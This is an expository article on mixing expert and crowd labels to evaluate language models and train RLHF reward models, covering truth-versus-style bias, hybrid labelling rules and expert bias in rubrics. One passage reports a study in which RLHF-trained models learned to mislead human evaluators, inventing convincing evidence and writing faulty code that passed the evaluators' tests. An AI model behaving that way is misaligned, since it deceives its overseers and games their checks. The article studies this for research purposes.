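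### Models that combine both kinds of label

In *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*, Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) present Maven, a hierarchical Bayesian model that combines expert and crowd labels on yes-or-no tasks to measure how well a machine-learning model performs. A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates several related unknown quantities together, so that evidence about one informs the others. Maven uses the ranking of the machine-learning model's scores rather than their raw values, so it can handle models whose scores follow very different distributions.

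The researchers tested Maven on simulated and real data, and Meta uses it to evaluate models in production. They report less bias than with crowd labels alone and less variance than with expert labels alone. An earlier abstract on the conference website reported that Maven cut labeling costs by 42% for one production model, with the same variance as the expert-only estimate and no distinguishable difference between the two estimates. The published abstract omits the 42% figure.

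A 42% saving would be valuable, but it comes from a single model, and two estimates can be indistinguishable when both are too imprecise to reveal a small bias. "Less biased" than the crowd is also a weaker claim than "unbiased", and the correction formula is unbiased however bad the crowd is, as long as the audit is random. A project that uses a Bayesian model like Maven can keep a random expert sample and check whether the simple correction gives a similar answer.

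*Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers pipelines that decide as they go whether to get another crowd vote on an item or send it to an expert. Each decision depends on earlier votes, so the expert labels are not a random sample and ordinary standard errors may be wrong. The paper proposes a rule for making these decisions and an estimator that combines the resulting labels. It reports substantially better labels and evaluations than existing methods on several datasets. The estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the right value as the data grow, but this alone guarantees little about its accuracy with 200 expert labels.

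### The correction moves towards the expert

All these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. Suppose 30% of the answers are false and the crowd's estimate is also 30%, but the expert wrongly marks one in 20 correct answers as false. The correction then moves the estimate to about 33.5%, and a larger audit only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong number.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out this assumption and describes one way to relax it, which is to use an expert panel's vote and add the panel's disagreement to the estimate's uncertainty. The panel's members can still all make the same mistake. A cheaper option is to have two experts independently audit the same 200 answers. If one puts the share of false answers at 30% and the other at 36%, the project should publish both figures, because the sampling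 margin around either one doesn't account for the choice of expert.

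## Labelling preference pairs for truthfulness

An expert auditor's job is clear when each label marks an answer as correct or incorrect. But much of the human feedback that developers collect on language models only records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use thousands of these preference pairs to train a reward model, whose scores guide the training of another model. A rater can prefer an answer for its accuracy, but also for its tone, length, formatting, or agreement with what the rater already believes, and a single vote doesn't show which of these decided it.

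### What a reward model learns from mixed votes

A conventional reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ until the probabilities fit the votes. If raters choose A 60% of the time, A's score ends up 0.41 higher than B's, whatever their reasons. Random mistakes narrow the score gap between a true answer and a false one, but a bias that most raters share can give the false answer the higher score.

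In a simplified example, a reward model scores an answer only on whether it is true (which adds $t$) and whether it sounds confident (which adds $c$). In most pairs the true answer is also the confident one, and raters choose it 95% of the time, so $t + c = \ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. In the other pairs the false answer sounds more confident, and raters choose the true one only 30% of the time, so $t - c = \ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$. Solving the two equations gives $t = 1.05$ and $c = 1.90$, so the reward model gives confidence almost twice as much weight as truth.

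The raters' average accuracy hides this. If a tenth of the pairs are of the second kind, raters choose the true answer 88.5% of the time overall. Yet only that tenth can teach the reward model to tell truth from confidence, because in all the other pairs both favour the same answer. If experts relabel just those pairs, so that the true answer wins 95% of the time there too, $t$ rises to 2.94 and $c$ falls to zero. (Real reward models read text, and probably recognise a confident tone more easily than a wrong dose, so they may do worse than this example suggests.)

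### How raters without help treat confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what influences the overall scores that crowd raters give models' answers. One group of raters scored answers from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

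The researchers then told the models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowd raters reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found in their own check of 300 examples, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Raters also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers' own labels served as the expert standard, which is a weakness because they knew what the study was testing.

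*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens after training on feedback of this kind. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

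| Task | What the reward imitated | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | General preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions about a passage | Human judgements of answers on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | The simple tests that evaluators tend to run | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the evaluators' mistakes, because the researchers had trained and screened them and paid more for correct judgements. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In programming, they wrote faulty code that still passed the evaluators' tests.

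One detail may make the first two results less general. The paper's list of training inputs gives the model the question and the answer options but not the passage. If the list is complete, the model had little to work with except invention. (Some of the paper's examples describe it as selecting fragments of the passage, which suggests that the list may be incomplete.)

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the human-like rewards. This is good evidence that the choice of label matters, but it doesn't show how a hybrid label would perform, because the reward came from the answer key and the programs' full test suites, which most annotation projects don't have.

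Both studies used models that are now several generations old. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a newer but very small test. Annotators could see the source material while comparing answers, and they called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. In 16 of the other 57, they preferred the answer that a language model had scored as less correct. The model may have been wrong in some of those cases, so the test only suggests that annotators still sometimes prefer the less correct answer.

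### A label in two steps

A hybrid pipeline can ask about truth and preference separately:

1. An expert writes the reference facts or rubric for the question and lists the disqualifying errors.
2. Raters read one answer at a time and mark each fact as present, absent or contradicted.
3. Raters then compare the answers and say which would be more useful if both were accurate.
4. A rule that the project has written down in advance combines the two results.
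5. An expert decides pairs on which the facts and the preference favour different answers, plus a random sample of the rest.

Raters mark facts first because their overall impression of an answer can influence how they mark errors. Hosking and colleagues showed some raters answers written for a different prompt, and those raters reported more factual errors, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Marking facts first can't fully prevent this, so a project with enough raters should give the two steps to different people. Raters also need the expert's list, not just an instruction to find errors. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that the quality of crowd raters' error marking varied even after a qualification test.

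Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The two answers are:

> **A.** Yes, ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. Take it with food, which protects your stomach and prevents bleeding. If the headache is sudden and severe, get emergency care.

> **B.** It's probably better to avoid ibuprofen, since you take warfarin. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice, but you may want to ask your pharmacist.

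Four of five raters prefer A, which sounds more certain and gives clearer instructions. The majority marks on the expert's four facts are below (the votes and marks are invented).

| Reference fact | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor advises it | Contradicted | Present |
| Taking it with food does not remove the bleeding risk | Contradicted | Absent |
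| Paracetamol is usually safer for an occasional headache | Absent | Present |
| A sudden, severe headache needs emergency care | Present | Absent |

A gets one fact of four right (25%) and B gets two (50%). A weighted rule adds this fact score to the share of raters who preferred the answer:

$$S = w \times \text{fact score} + (1 - w) \times \text{preference share}$$

| Rule | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
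| Plain vote | 80% | 20% | A is better |
| Weighted, $w = 0.5$ | 52.5% | 35% | A is better |
| Weighted, $w = 0.8$ | 36% | 44% | B is better |
| Truth first | Disqualified | Not disqualified | B is better |

Even with equal weights, the dangerous answer is labelled as the better one. B wins only if the facts count for more than 71% of the score, because bad advice about a drug is scored like any other missing fact. Under a truth-first rule, an answer with a disqualifying error loses regardless of the votes.

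The rule can also be too strict. If any factual slip decides the pair, "Ask your doctor" beats a thorough answer with one wrong date, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that make few claims. A sensible compromise is that only the expert's disqualifying errors override the vote, and the weighted score decides everything else. If both answers contain a disqualifying error, the project should discard the pair, because training on it would raise the score of a dangerous answer.

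In this example, B does better on the facts but most raters voted for A, so the pair goes to an expert. The expert checks whether A really contradicts the reference and whether the error matters enough to decide the label. Expert time is well spent on these pairs because they help the reward model learn to separate truth from tone. However, if raters overlook A's error and also prefer A, no conflict appears, and only the random sample can catch the mistake.

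Recent projects have used similar rules. For an audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the reference answer and put correctness first, using length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. They could also choose "both bad". *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) derives each preference from separate labels for faithfulness to the sources, correctness and completeness, considered in a fixed order.

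The legal project also tested how much its labels depended on the judge, although all its judges were language models. Four models agreed only moderately on faithfulness, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38, and better on correctness, at 0.77. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same preferred response and only 1.2% reversed. A fixed rule for building pairs can therefore produce the same preferences despite many disagreements about individual labels.

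### Expert pools in published preference data

The best-documented recent dataset is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Raters of science and mathematics prompts needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. General prompts, almost half of the total, went to raters who needed neither. Three to five people judged each pair. They could search the web but not use language models.

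The guidelines nearly follow the two-step procedure. Raters first score each answer for correctness and completeness, tick a box if it contains incorrect information, and give their preference at the end. But the guidelines tell raters to base that preference mainly on overall helpfulness, with correctness second. They also exclude requests for medical, legal and financial advice, so the dataset doesn't show how the approach works where false answers are most dangerous.

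Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA keep the three most similar votes on each pair and discard pairs on which even those differ widely. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is high partly because they removed disagreements. The filter may also remove some of the most useful pairs for teaching truthfulness, if raters split because some noticed an error and others preferred the style. A hybrid pipeline would send those pairs to an expert.

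Style still affects how the resulting reward models score answers. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one when their length and formatting vary. The table shows how often two of NVIDIA's models chose a concise correct answer.

| Style of the incorrect answer | Model trained on English data | Model trained on multilingual data |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
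| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings and lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

Specialists labeled about 42% of the English model's training pairs, but this did not keep length from influencing its reward. The model did little better than guessing when the wrong answer was long and well formatted. Length affected the multilingual model less, but its raters worked for a different company and saw different prompts, so the reason isn't clear.

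The instructions given to specialists also matter. A model trained only on the code pairs chose the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, another test of correctness. Wang and colleagues suspect the score is so low because the guidelines also asked raters to reward comments and good coding style. This explanation is plausible, but the published percentages imply that the test has only about 42 coding pairs, so different results on a few of them could change the score substantially.

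Other projects use experts differently:

- *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese dataset, assigns prompts to 29 professional annotators according to their subject knowledge. Two annotators label each item independently and discuss their disagreements. Unresolved cases go to data teams and finally to the developers of the algorithm, who may know less about the subject than the annotators. An annotator completes about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes.
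- *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for models that read images and text, hired specialists in 30 subjects at $250 an hour. They judged correctness as well as preference, but the project still found it hard to get them to agree. For some tasks it kept only answers that experts considered fully correct and paired each with an incorrect one, so nobody had to weigh truth against style.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared labeling methods against its own gold set. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, people without language-model tools matched the gold label 81% of the time and models alone 75%. Combining models with human curation raised this to 87%, and retrieving relevant examples as well raised it to 93%. On subjective pairs, human curation with models reached 77%, about the same as people alone (76%). The combination therefore helped mainly with pairs on which someone could check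 the facts, although the team's own procedure had produced the standard.

None of these projects follows the full two-step procedure with a crowd. They mostly use experts as better-qualified raters, so the labels still mix the experts' judgments of truth with their personal preferences.

### How far experts agree on which answer is better

Experts also disagree about which response is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by language models. Three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the roughly 50% agreement expected by chance with two options, was only 0.43.

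Before the experts saw the reports, the researchers removed those with obvious factual errors and kept the two best for each question. The 71.4% therefore measures agreement on difficult choices between good reports, and is weak evidence of how often experts would agree that an answer is false. Agreement was higher on law (0.50) and science (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35), perhaps because checkable facts make agreement easier.

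Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a practical upper limit for models trained on these labels. They compare it with the 65.7% accuracy of their best model, which writes a rubric for each question and uses it to predict the experts' majority vote. But the limit isn't necessarily that low, because a majority of three is more stable than a single vote. Suppose that on every pair each expert has the same probability *p* of choosing the more popular report. Then

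$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2 = 0.714$$

so *p* is 0.83, and a model that always chose the more popular report would match the majority of three 92% of the time. The limit would fall to 71.4% only if experts always agreed on 43% of the pairs and were equally likely to choose either report on the other 57%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the model may have much more room to improve than the comparison implies.

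An expert's preference between two sound answers is a noisy label. A crowd's preference may be noisy too, but it costs less. That is a reason for a hybrid pipeline to spend expert hours on reference facts and conflicting pairs, and to let the crowd choose between answers that have no disqualifying errors.

### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have trained models on crowd-only, expert-only and hybrid preference labels and compared how truthful they become. A fairly close comparison is between NVIDIA's separate reward models for general and science prompts. The science model scored higher on RM-Bench (78.4% to 77.1%), while the general model scored higher on JudgeBench (69.7% to 68.9%). The science model had about a quarter as many training pairs, which might suggest that specialist labels are more valuable, but the prompts also differed, so the comparison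 can't isolate the effect of expertise.

*REALM* (2026) shows that models can learn well from raters of very uneven quality by estimating each rater's reliability during training. On one dataset, where half the raters matched the gold labels barely more often than chance, its model reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for a model trained on the gold labels. But the tasks were classification, not preference, and errors that most raters share remain a problem, as they do for the Dawid–Skene model.

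A first version of the missing experiment could use MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025). Each pair has four judgements, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd raters. Each person gave an overall preference and separate ones for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* trains on one of the four judgements, picked at random, and tests against a majority of all four, so it doesn't compare the two groups.

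Researchers could train three reward models on the same MultiPref pairs, starting from the same language model. One would learn from the crowd's overall preferences and one from the experts'. The third would also learn from the crowd's overall preferences, except on pairs where these conflicted with the crowd's truthfulness preferences. On those pairs, it would learn from an expert's truthfulness preference. This would only approximate the full procedure, because the raters would not have had reference facts written by an expert.

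A proper test would collect new labels with those references. It would compare the methods once with the same number of pairs and once with the same budget, since a crowd can label more pairs for the same money. Each reward model would train its own copy of a language model, and the training would be repeated several times to show how much results vary by chance. Experts outside the labeling project would fact-check the answers without a tight time limit and without knowing which model wrote them.

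To detect an improvement in truthfulness from 80% to 85% with 80% power, the researchers would need about 900 answers from each model. At $5 per review, checking three models would cost $13,500, before repeat runs. Using the same questions for all three would somewhat reduce the number of answers needed. The researchers should also have raters judge the false answers under a time limit, as Wen and colleagues did. If training on hybrid labels makes a model slightly more accurate but its remaining errors much more convincing, the model might be no better for the people who use it.

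## Measuring how much expert bias reaches the labels

It makes sense to let experts decide what counts as true, as long as their criteria are about truth. But experts also have opinions about how much risk is acceptable, what patients ought to do and how a good answer should sound. If a rubric includes those opinions, raters apply them the same way they apply facts, and the finished labels don't show which judgments were based on opinion.

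### What experts know and what they value

Suppose a healthy man of 60 asks whether he should have a PSA test, a blood test that doctors use to look for signs of prostate cancer. A model answers:

> Yes. It's a simple blood test, and men of your age should have one. If the result is normal, you don't have prostate cancer.

The last sentence is false, because some men with prostate cancer have a normal result, so an expert who rejects it is using medical knowledge. The advice that men of his age should have the test also depends on values. Screening can find a dangerous cancer early, but it also finds cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating those can leave a man incontinent or impotent. Two doctors who agree on all the probabilities can still give different advice, because they weigh an avoided death against years of side effects differently. The criterion "Recommends the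 test" therefore reflects its author's values, however experienced the author is.

One way to find such criteria is to check what evidence supports each one. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes in medical AI, reports such a check of HealthBench Professional, a companion to HealthBench. A language model compared the criteria with clinical guidelines, and the researchers inspected the results.

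| Result of the check | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| Not a clinical matter (such as formatting) | 150 |

Of the 985 clinical criteria, 104 (11%) had no supporting guideline. Some may reflect sound knowledge that the guideline left out, but a project looking for its experts' opinions should start with these criteria and the 150 non-clinical ones. The check can't fully rule out opinion in the other 881. Guidelines also involve value judgments, such as how to weigh deaths against side effects in PSA testing, and an expert can show a preference by choosing which well-supported facts to ask about.

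### Routes from the expert to the label

An expert's lean can reach the labels at several points in the pipeline.

| Route | Labels it can change | Example from the PSA question |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria included or left out | Every answer scored with the rubric | No criterion about the harms of treatment |
| Weights | Every weighted score | Six points for advising the test, two for explaining its harms |
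| Reference answer | Every answer to that question | "Men of your age should have the test" |
| Gold questions | Every item, because they determine who votes | Raters fail if they accept "It's your choice" |
| Adjudication | Escalated items only | The adjudicator rejects answers that don't recommend the test |

Expert bias is hardest to notice when it leaves a criterion out of the rubric. Raters who dislike a listed criterion can vote against it, but an omitted one gets no votes and so produces no disagreement.

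An expert's choice of weights can change an answer's score even when the votes stay the same. With the weights in the table, an answer that advises the test but ignores its harms scores 75%. The same answer would score 25% if an expert reversed the weights.

A reference answer can carry as much of its author's judgement as a full rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared how six inexpensive language models graded the same answers with either the full rubric or only the official answer. Their reliability was almost identical, at 0.880 with the rubric and 0.888 with the answer alone (1 is perfect). Human raters may behave differently, but a project that discards a one-sided rubric and keeps the same author's reference answer has probably not removed the bias. A one-sided reference can also pass any fact check, unlike the wrong references discussed earlier.

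Gold questions can exclude most raters who disagree with the expert. Suppose a test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, and six of the questions depend on the expert's opinion about screening. A rater who shares that opinion and has a 90% chance of giving the expected answer to each question passes 96% of the time. An equally knowledgeable rater with the opposite opinion has the same 90% chance on the 14 factual questions but only a 10% chance on the other six, and passes 3% of the time. If 40% of recruits hold the opposite opinion, they make up about 2% of those who pass.

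The test affects later labels just as strongly. On new answers that depend on the same opinion, a majority of five untested recruits would side with the expert 65% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority of five who passed. This increase occurs even though none of the recruits has learned any medicine. Those who passed also agree with each other more often, so fewer of these answers reach an adjudicator.

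The adjudicator's own bias affects fewer labels. If a project escalates 20% of its answers, replacing the adjudicator with one who rejects 15 percentage points more of them raises the overall rejection rate by 3 points. The bias spreads further only if the project uses adjudicated items as examples or gold questions.

### A test with two groups of experts

To measure how much of a lean gets through, a project can let two groups of experts build the pipeline separately and compare the results:

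1. Choose two groups that might lean differently, such as urologists and family doctors, or doctors from two countries.
2. Have each group judge the same random sample of answers directly, without a rubric.
3. Have each group write its own rubric, reference answers and gold questions without seeing the other group's.
4. Assign each rater at random to one group's materials, and have both crowds label the same answers.
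5. Send each crowd's disputes to adjudicators from the matching group.

The share of the experts' difference that reaches the labels is

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{\text{crowd}_A - \text{crowd}_B}{\text{experts}_A - \text{experts}_B}$$

where each term is the share of answers that the group labeled incorrect. Here is an invented result.

| Labels | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
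| Experts' own verdicts | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Crowd with rubric and reference answers | 36% | 29% | 7 |
| After removing raters who failed the gold questions | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| After adjudication | 37% | 28% | 9 |

The experts differ by 15 points, and 9 of those points reach the final labels, a pass-through of 60%. Raters were assigned to materials at random, so the two crowds should have been alike at the start, apart from sampling error. The middle rows show that most of the gap comes from the rubric and reference answers, and a project that keeps its original votes can calculate those rows at no extra cost. A third crowd without any expert materials would show whether each group's pipeline raised or lowered the share of answers labeled incorrect. If that crowd marks 32% of the answers as incorrect, group A's pipeline raised the share by 5 points and group B's lowered it by 4.

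The pass-through measures all of the experts' influence, including the influence the project wants. If group A finds real errors that group B misses, the gap should reach the labels. Sorting the answers beforehand by whether they depend on a value judgment helps separate this influence from that of the experts' values. If half of the answers depend on one, and the two crowds end up 16 points apart on that half and 2 points apart on the rest, most of the 9-point gap comes from values.

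Each group should write at least two or three rubrics, each by a different author working separately, so that the project can compare the gap between groups with the gaps inside them. Any two authors write different rubrics, even within one specialty. If crowds using two urologists' rubrics end up 4 points apart, a 9-point gap between urologists and family doctors could partly reflect the individual authors rather than their specialties.

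The ratio is also imprecise. Suppose all four sets of verdicts cover 500 answers, and the two crowds' labels differ on 15% of them while the two expert groups' verdicts differ on 25%. The ratio is then 60%, with a margin of error of about 28 points if the errors in the two gaps are independent. Halving that margin would take 2,000 answers. At the invented prices used earlier, 500 answers would cost $5,000 for the experts' direct verdicts, $1,600 for each extra rubric and $625 for the second crowd's votes.

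A project that can't do this can show its finished rubric to experts from another setting and ask which criteria they would drop, add or reweight. It can use the existing votes to recalculate scores with criteria dropped or reweighted, so only added criteria need new votes. This check takes a few hours of expert time and covers two of the main routes by which expert bias reaches the labels, but it can't detect the effects of gold questions or the reference answer.

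Neither version can detect a bias that both groups share. For example, two groups of doctors from the same country may make the same assumptions about what patients can afford, and the gap between their crowds' labels would then be close to zero.

### What existing studies measure

No published study seems to have measured how much expert bias passes from experts' own verdicts, through the materials they write, to a crowd's labels, but there is evidence on separate parts of this path.

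Rubric authors differ a good deal even when they work from the same reference answer. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from business school cases, part of which was checked by three people with experience grading such cases. On ten shared assignments, each person read the same case and instructor's solution, independently wrote a rubric and used it to grade the same AI-generated answer. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two people's rubrics for the same question differed by 3.6 criteria on average. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores (14 of 30) were within ten percentage points of each other. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

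Because each annotator also did the grading, the study can't separate differences between rubrics from differences in how strictly people applied them. The number of criteria is also a poor measure of how much two rubrics have in common. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compares three sets of rubrics that one language model wrote for the same programming tasks. All three averaged between 10.4 and 10.5 criteria, yet scores varied four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). Differences in the authors' training or country can't explain this variation, since the same model wrote all the rubrics, so a project shouldn't treat every gap between two human authors as a sign of bias.

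The best-known study of the next step, how bias passes from instructions to the crowd, is about writing data. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language datasets whose creators had given crowd workers a few examples and asked them to write more items. The researchers found the most common word pattern in each set of instructions, then searched for it in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the items the crowd wrote. In Quoref, a reading test about who or what a text refers to, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the crowd's questions began with "What is the name".

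Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because in several datasets the pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin. But the pattern became much less common when the researchers repeated the task for two datasets without showing examples, which is stronger evidence that the examples influenced annotators. The bias also affected models trained on the data. On seven of the datasets, smaller models trained only on items with the pattern had an average F1 of 55.9 on new items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it. The gap was smaller for larger models.

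These percentages can't be used to estimate how much expert bias reaches the labels in a labeling project, because writers have more freedom to imitate than raters, who only choose between labels. But they do show that raters may learn more from examples than the rubric's author meant to teach. If every example of a good medical answer in a rubric ends with "see your doctor", raters may start to treat that sentence as a requirement.

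Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran the study closest to the two-group test, reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
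| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

If every post had split a group the same way, 73.9% agreement would mean a split of about 17 to 3, and 93.7% would mean one between 19 to 1 and unanimity. A short definition had no measurable effect, so the detail in the longer guidelines made the difference. This result is usually treated as a reason to write better guidelines, but it equally measures how thoroughly the guideline writer's view can replace the raters' own. However, the experiment had only one set of detailed guidelines, and the published results give agreement within each group, not how often each group called a post hateful. A full test of expert bias would add a second set of guidelines, written by people with a different view of hate speech, and record how both sets of writers would label the posts themselves.

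*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016), an early comparison of experts and crowds, compared hate speech labels from feminist and anti-racism activists with labels from crowd workers. It found that the crowd workers were more likely to call a post hate speech. The activists may have known more, for example about how a community uses a word among its own members, or they may have preferred a narrower definition. The comparison can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't measure how far one group's view would spread through a rubric, because each group labeled the posts directly.

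### Regional assumptions in HealthBench

The most specific criticism of expert-written rubrics comes from *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025). It argues that HealthBench relies on physicians' opinions where it could use stronger clinical evidence, and so risks building regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the scores. It cites the benchmark's thin coverage of neglected tropical diseases and criteria that don't match local guidelines. It proposes linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with better evidence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies this work as a proposal and notes that it included no evaluation, so the 2025 paper doesn't show how many scores would change.

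*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) describes cases from Myna Bolo, a system that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for users in India. HealthBench's rubrics sometimes gave low scores to answers that local clinicians would have considered safe and useful, because the criteria relied on American legal protections or prices in dollars. Users also tended to want a few clear next steps and warning signs rather than a detailed explanation. The legal and price criteria are factually wrong for patients in India, but the right amount of detail is a matter of preference, and arguably the patient's preference is the one that counts.

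*ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, describes HealthBench as written in English and without coverage of China's guidelines. HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Medmarks* (2026), so an international group of authors evidently doesn't prevent such gaps on its own.

Bias can also enter through the choice of questions, before anyone writes a criterion. In a collection of roughly 18,700 queries from health benchmarks, *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) counts 365 about COVID-19, 39 about malaria and 25 about tuberculosis. The two-group test would miss this bias because both crowds label answers to the same questions. A project can check for it by comparing the topics of its questions with those its intended users ask about.

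### The bias of the crowd without experts

Removing experts from the pipeline leaves the crowd's biases in place. The laypeople in Shekar and colleagues' study, for example, accepted most of the low-accuracy medical answers. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Instructions written to counter this bias reduced but did not eliminate it, so expert influence can also make labels fairer.

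Some crowds do well on politically charged material if the project controls who is in them. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentences. The researchers averaged the ratings of crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

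The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.62 on average, and at 0.56 on political articles. All three put an article in the same category (such as "true" or "misleading") 49.3% of the time. When raters could see the publisher's name, the ratings of a balanced crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and those of a crowd of 22 at 0.66. Ten crowd ratings cost about 90 cents.

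Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match the fact-checkers. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because its ratings were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is more stable than one person's ratings. A fourth fact-checker who correlated at 0.62 with each of the others would correlate at about 0.72 with their average, compared with 0.66 for the crowd. Still, the crowd came close after reading a few lines of each article. The experts also disagreed enough that labels from one fact-checker would have reflected many personal judgements, and Allen and colleagues warn against treating one fact-checker's verdicts as the truth.

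Democrats' ratings matched the fact-checkers' better than Republicans' did, even on articles that weren't political. Democrats may have been more accurate on these articles, or the fact-checkers may have been biased toward Democrats' views. We can't tell which from this study, because the fact-checkers' ratings are its only standard of accuracy. Using a balanced crowd instead of only Democrats did not significantly reduce agreement with the fact-checkers in this study.

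Balancing a crowd by party works best when the two parties lean in opposite directions by similar amounts. It doesn't correct an assumption that most Americans share. The researchers add that in a country with a large majority and a small minority, averaging could let the majority certify falsehoods about the minority. For medical answers, it isn't clear which groups a project should balance. There could be a case for balancing patients with doctors, rich countries with poor ones, or old people with young people.

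Whether an expert's bias is worth accepting depends on how large the crowd's bias is. In the invented example, the unaided crowd called 32% of the answers incorrect. If a careful review of the evidence put the true figure at 36%, group A's pipeline, at 37%, would have reduced the error from 4 points to 1, while group B's, at 28%, would have doubled it to 8. An overall rate can be right even when many individual labels are wrong, so the project should also compare the labels item by item. For checkable facts about drugs, most experts should resemble group A. This comparison can't be made for the question of whether a man of 60 should have a PSA test, because there is no true rate.

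### Enforcing one view or recording many

For such questions, a project has to decide what its labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a single view set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to train a model that enforces its content policy consistently, while a researcher studying how people disagree about hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that projects that never choose between the two end up with labels that neither follow one standard nor represent a range of opinion.

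The main argument for enforcing one view is that everyone can see it. A reader can find the criterion about recommending a PSA test in the guidelines and object to it, which they could not do if the same opinion were hidden in hundreds of individual votes. Quality control is also simpler, because each disagreement points to a rater's mistake or a gap in the guidelines. The main argument against enforcing one view is that somebody has to choose it, and people who had no part in the choice may have their beliefs recorded as errors.

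Recording many views avoids that choice but is expensive to do properly. Five crowd raters can't represent a population. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected opinions from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless click, since no label counts as wrong. Merging such votes into a majority label discards the range of views they were collected to record.

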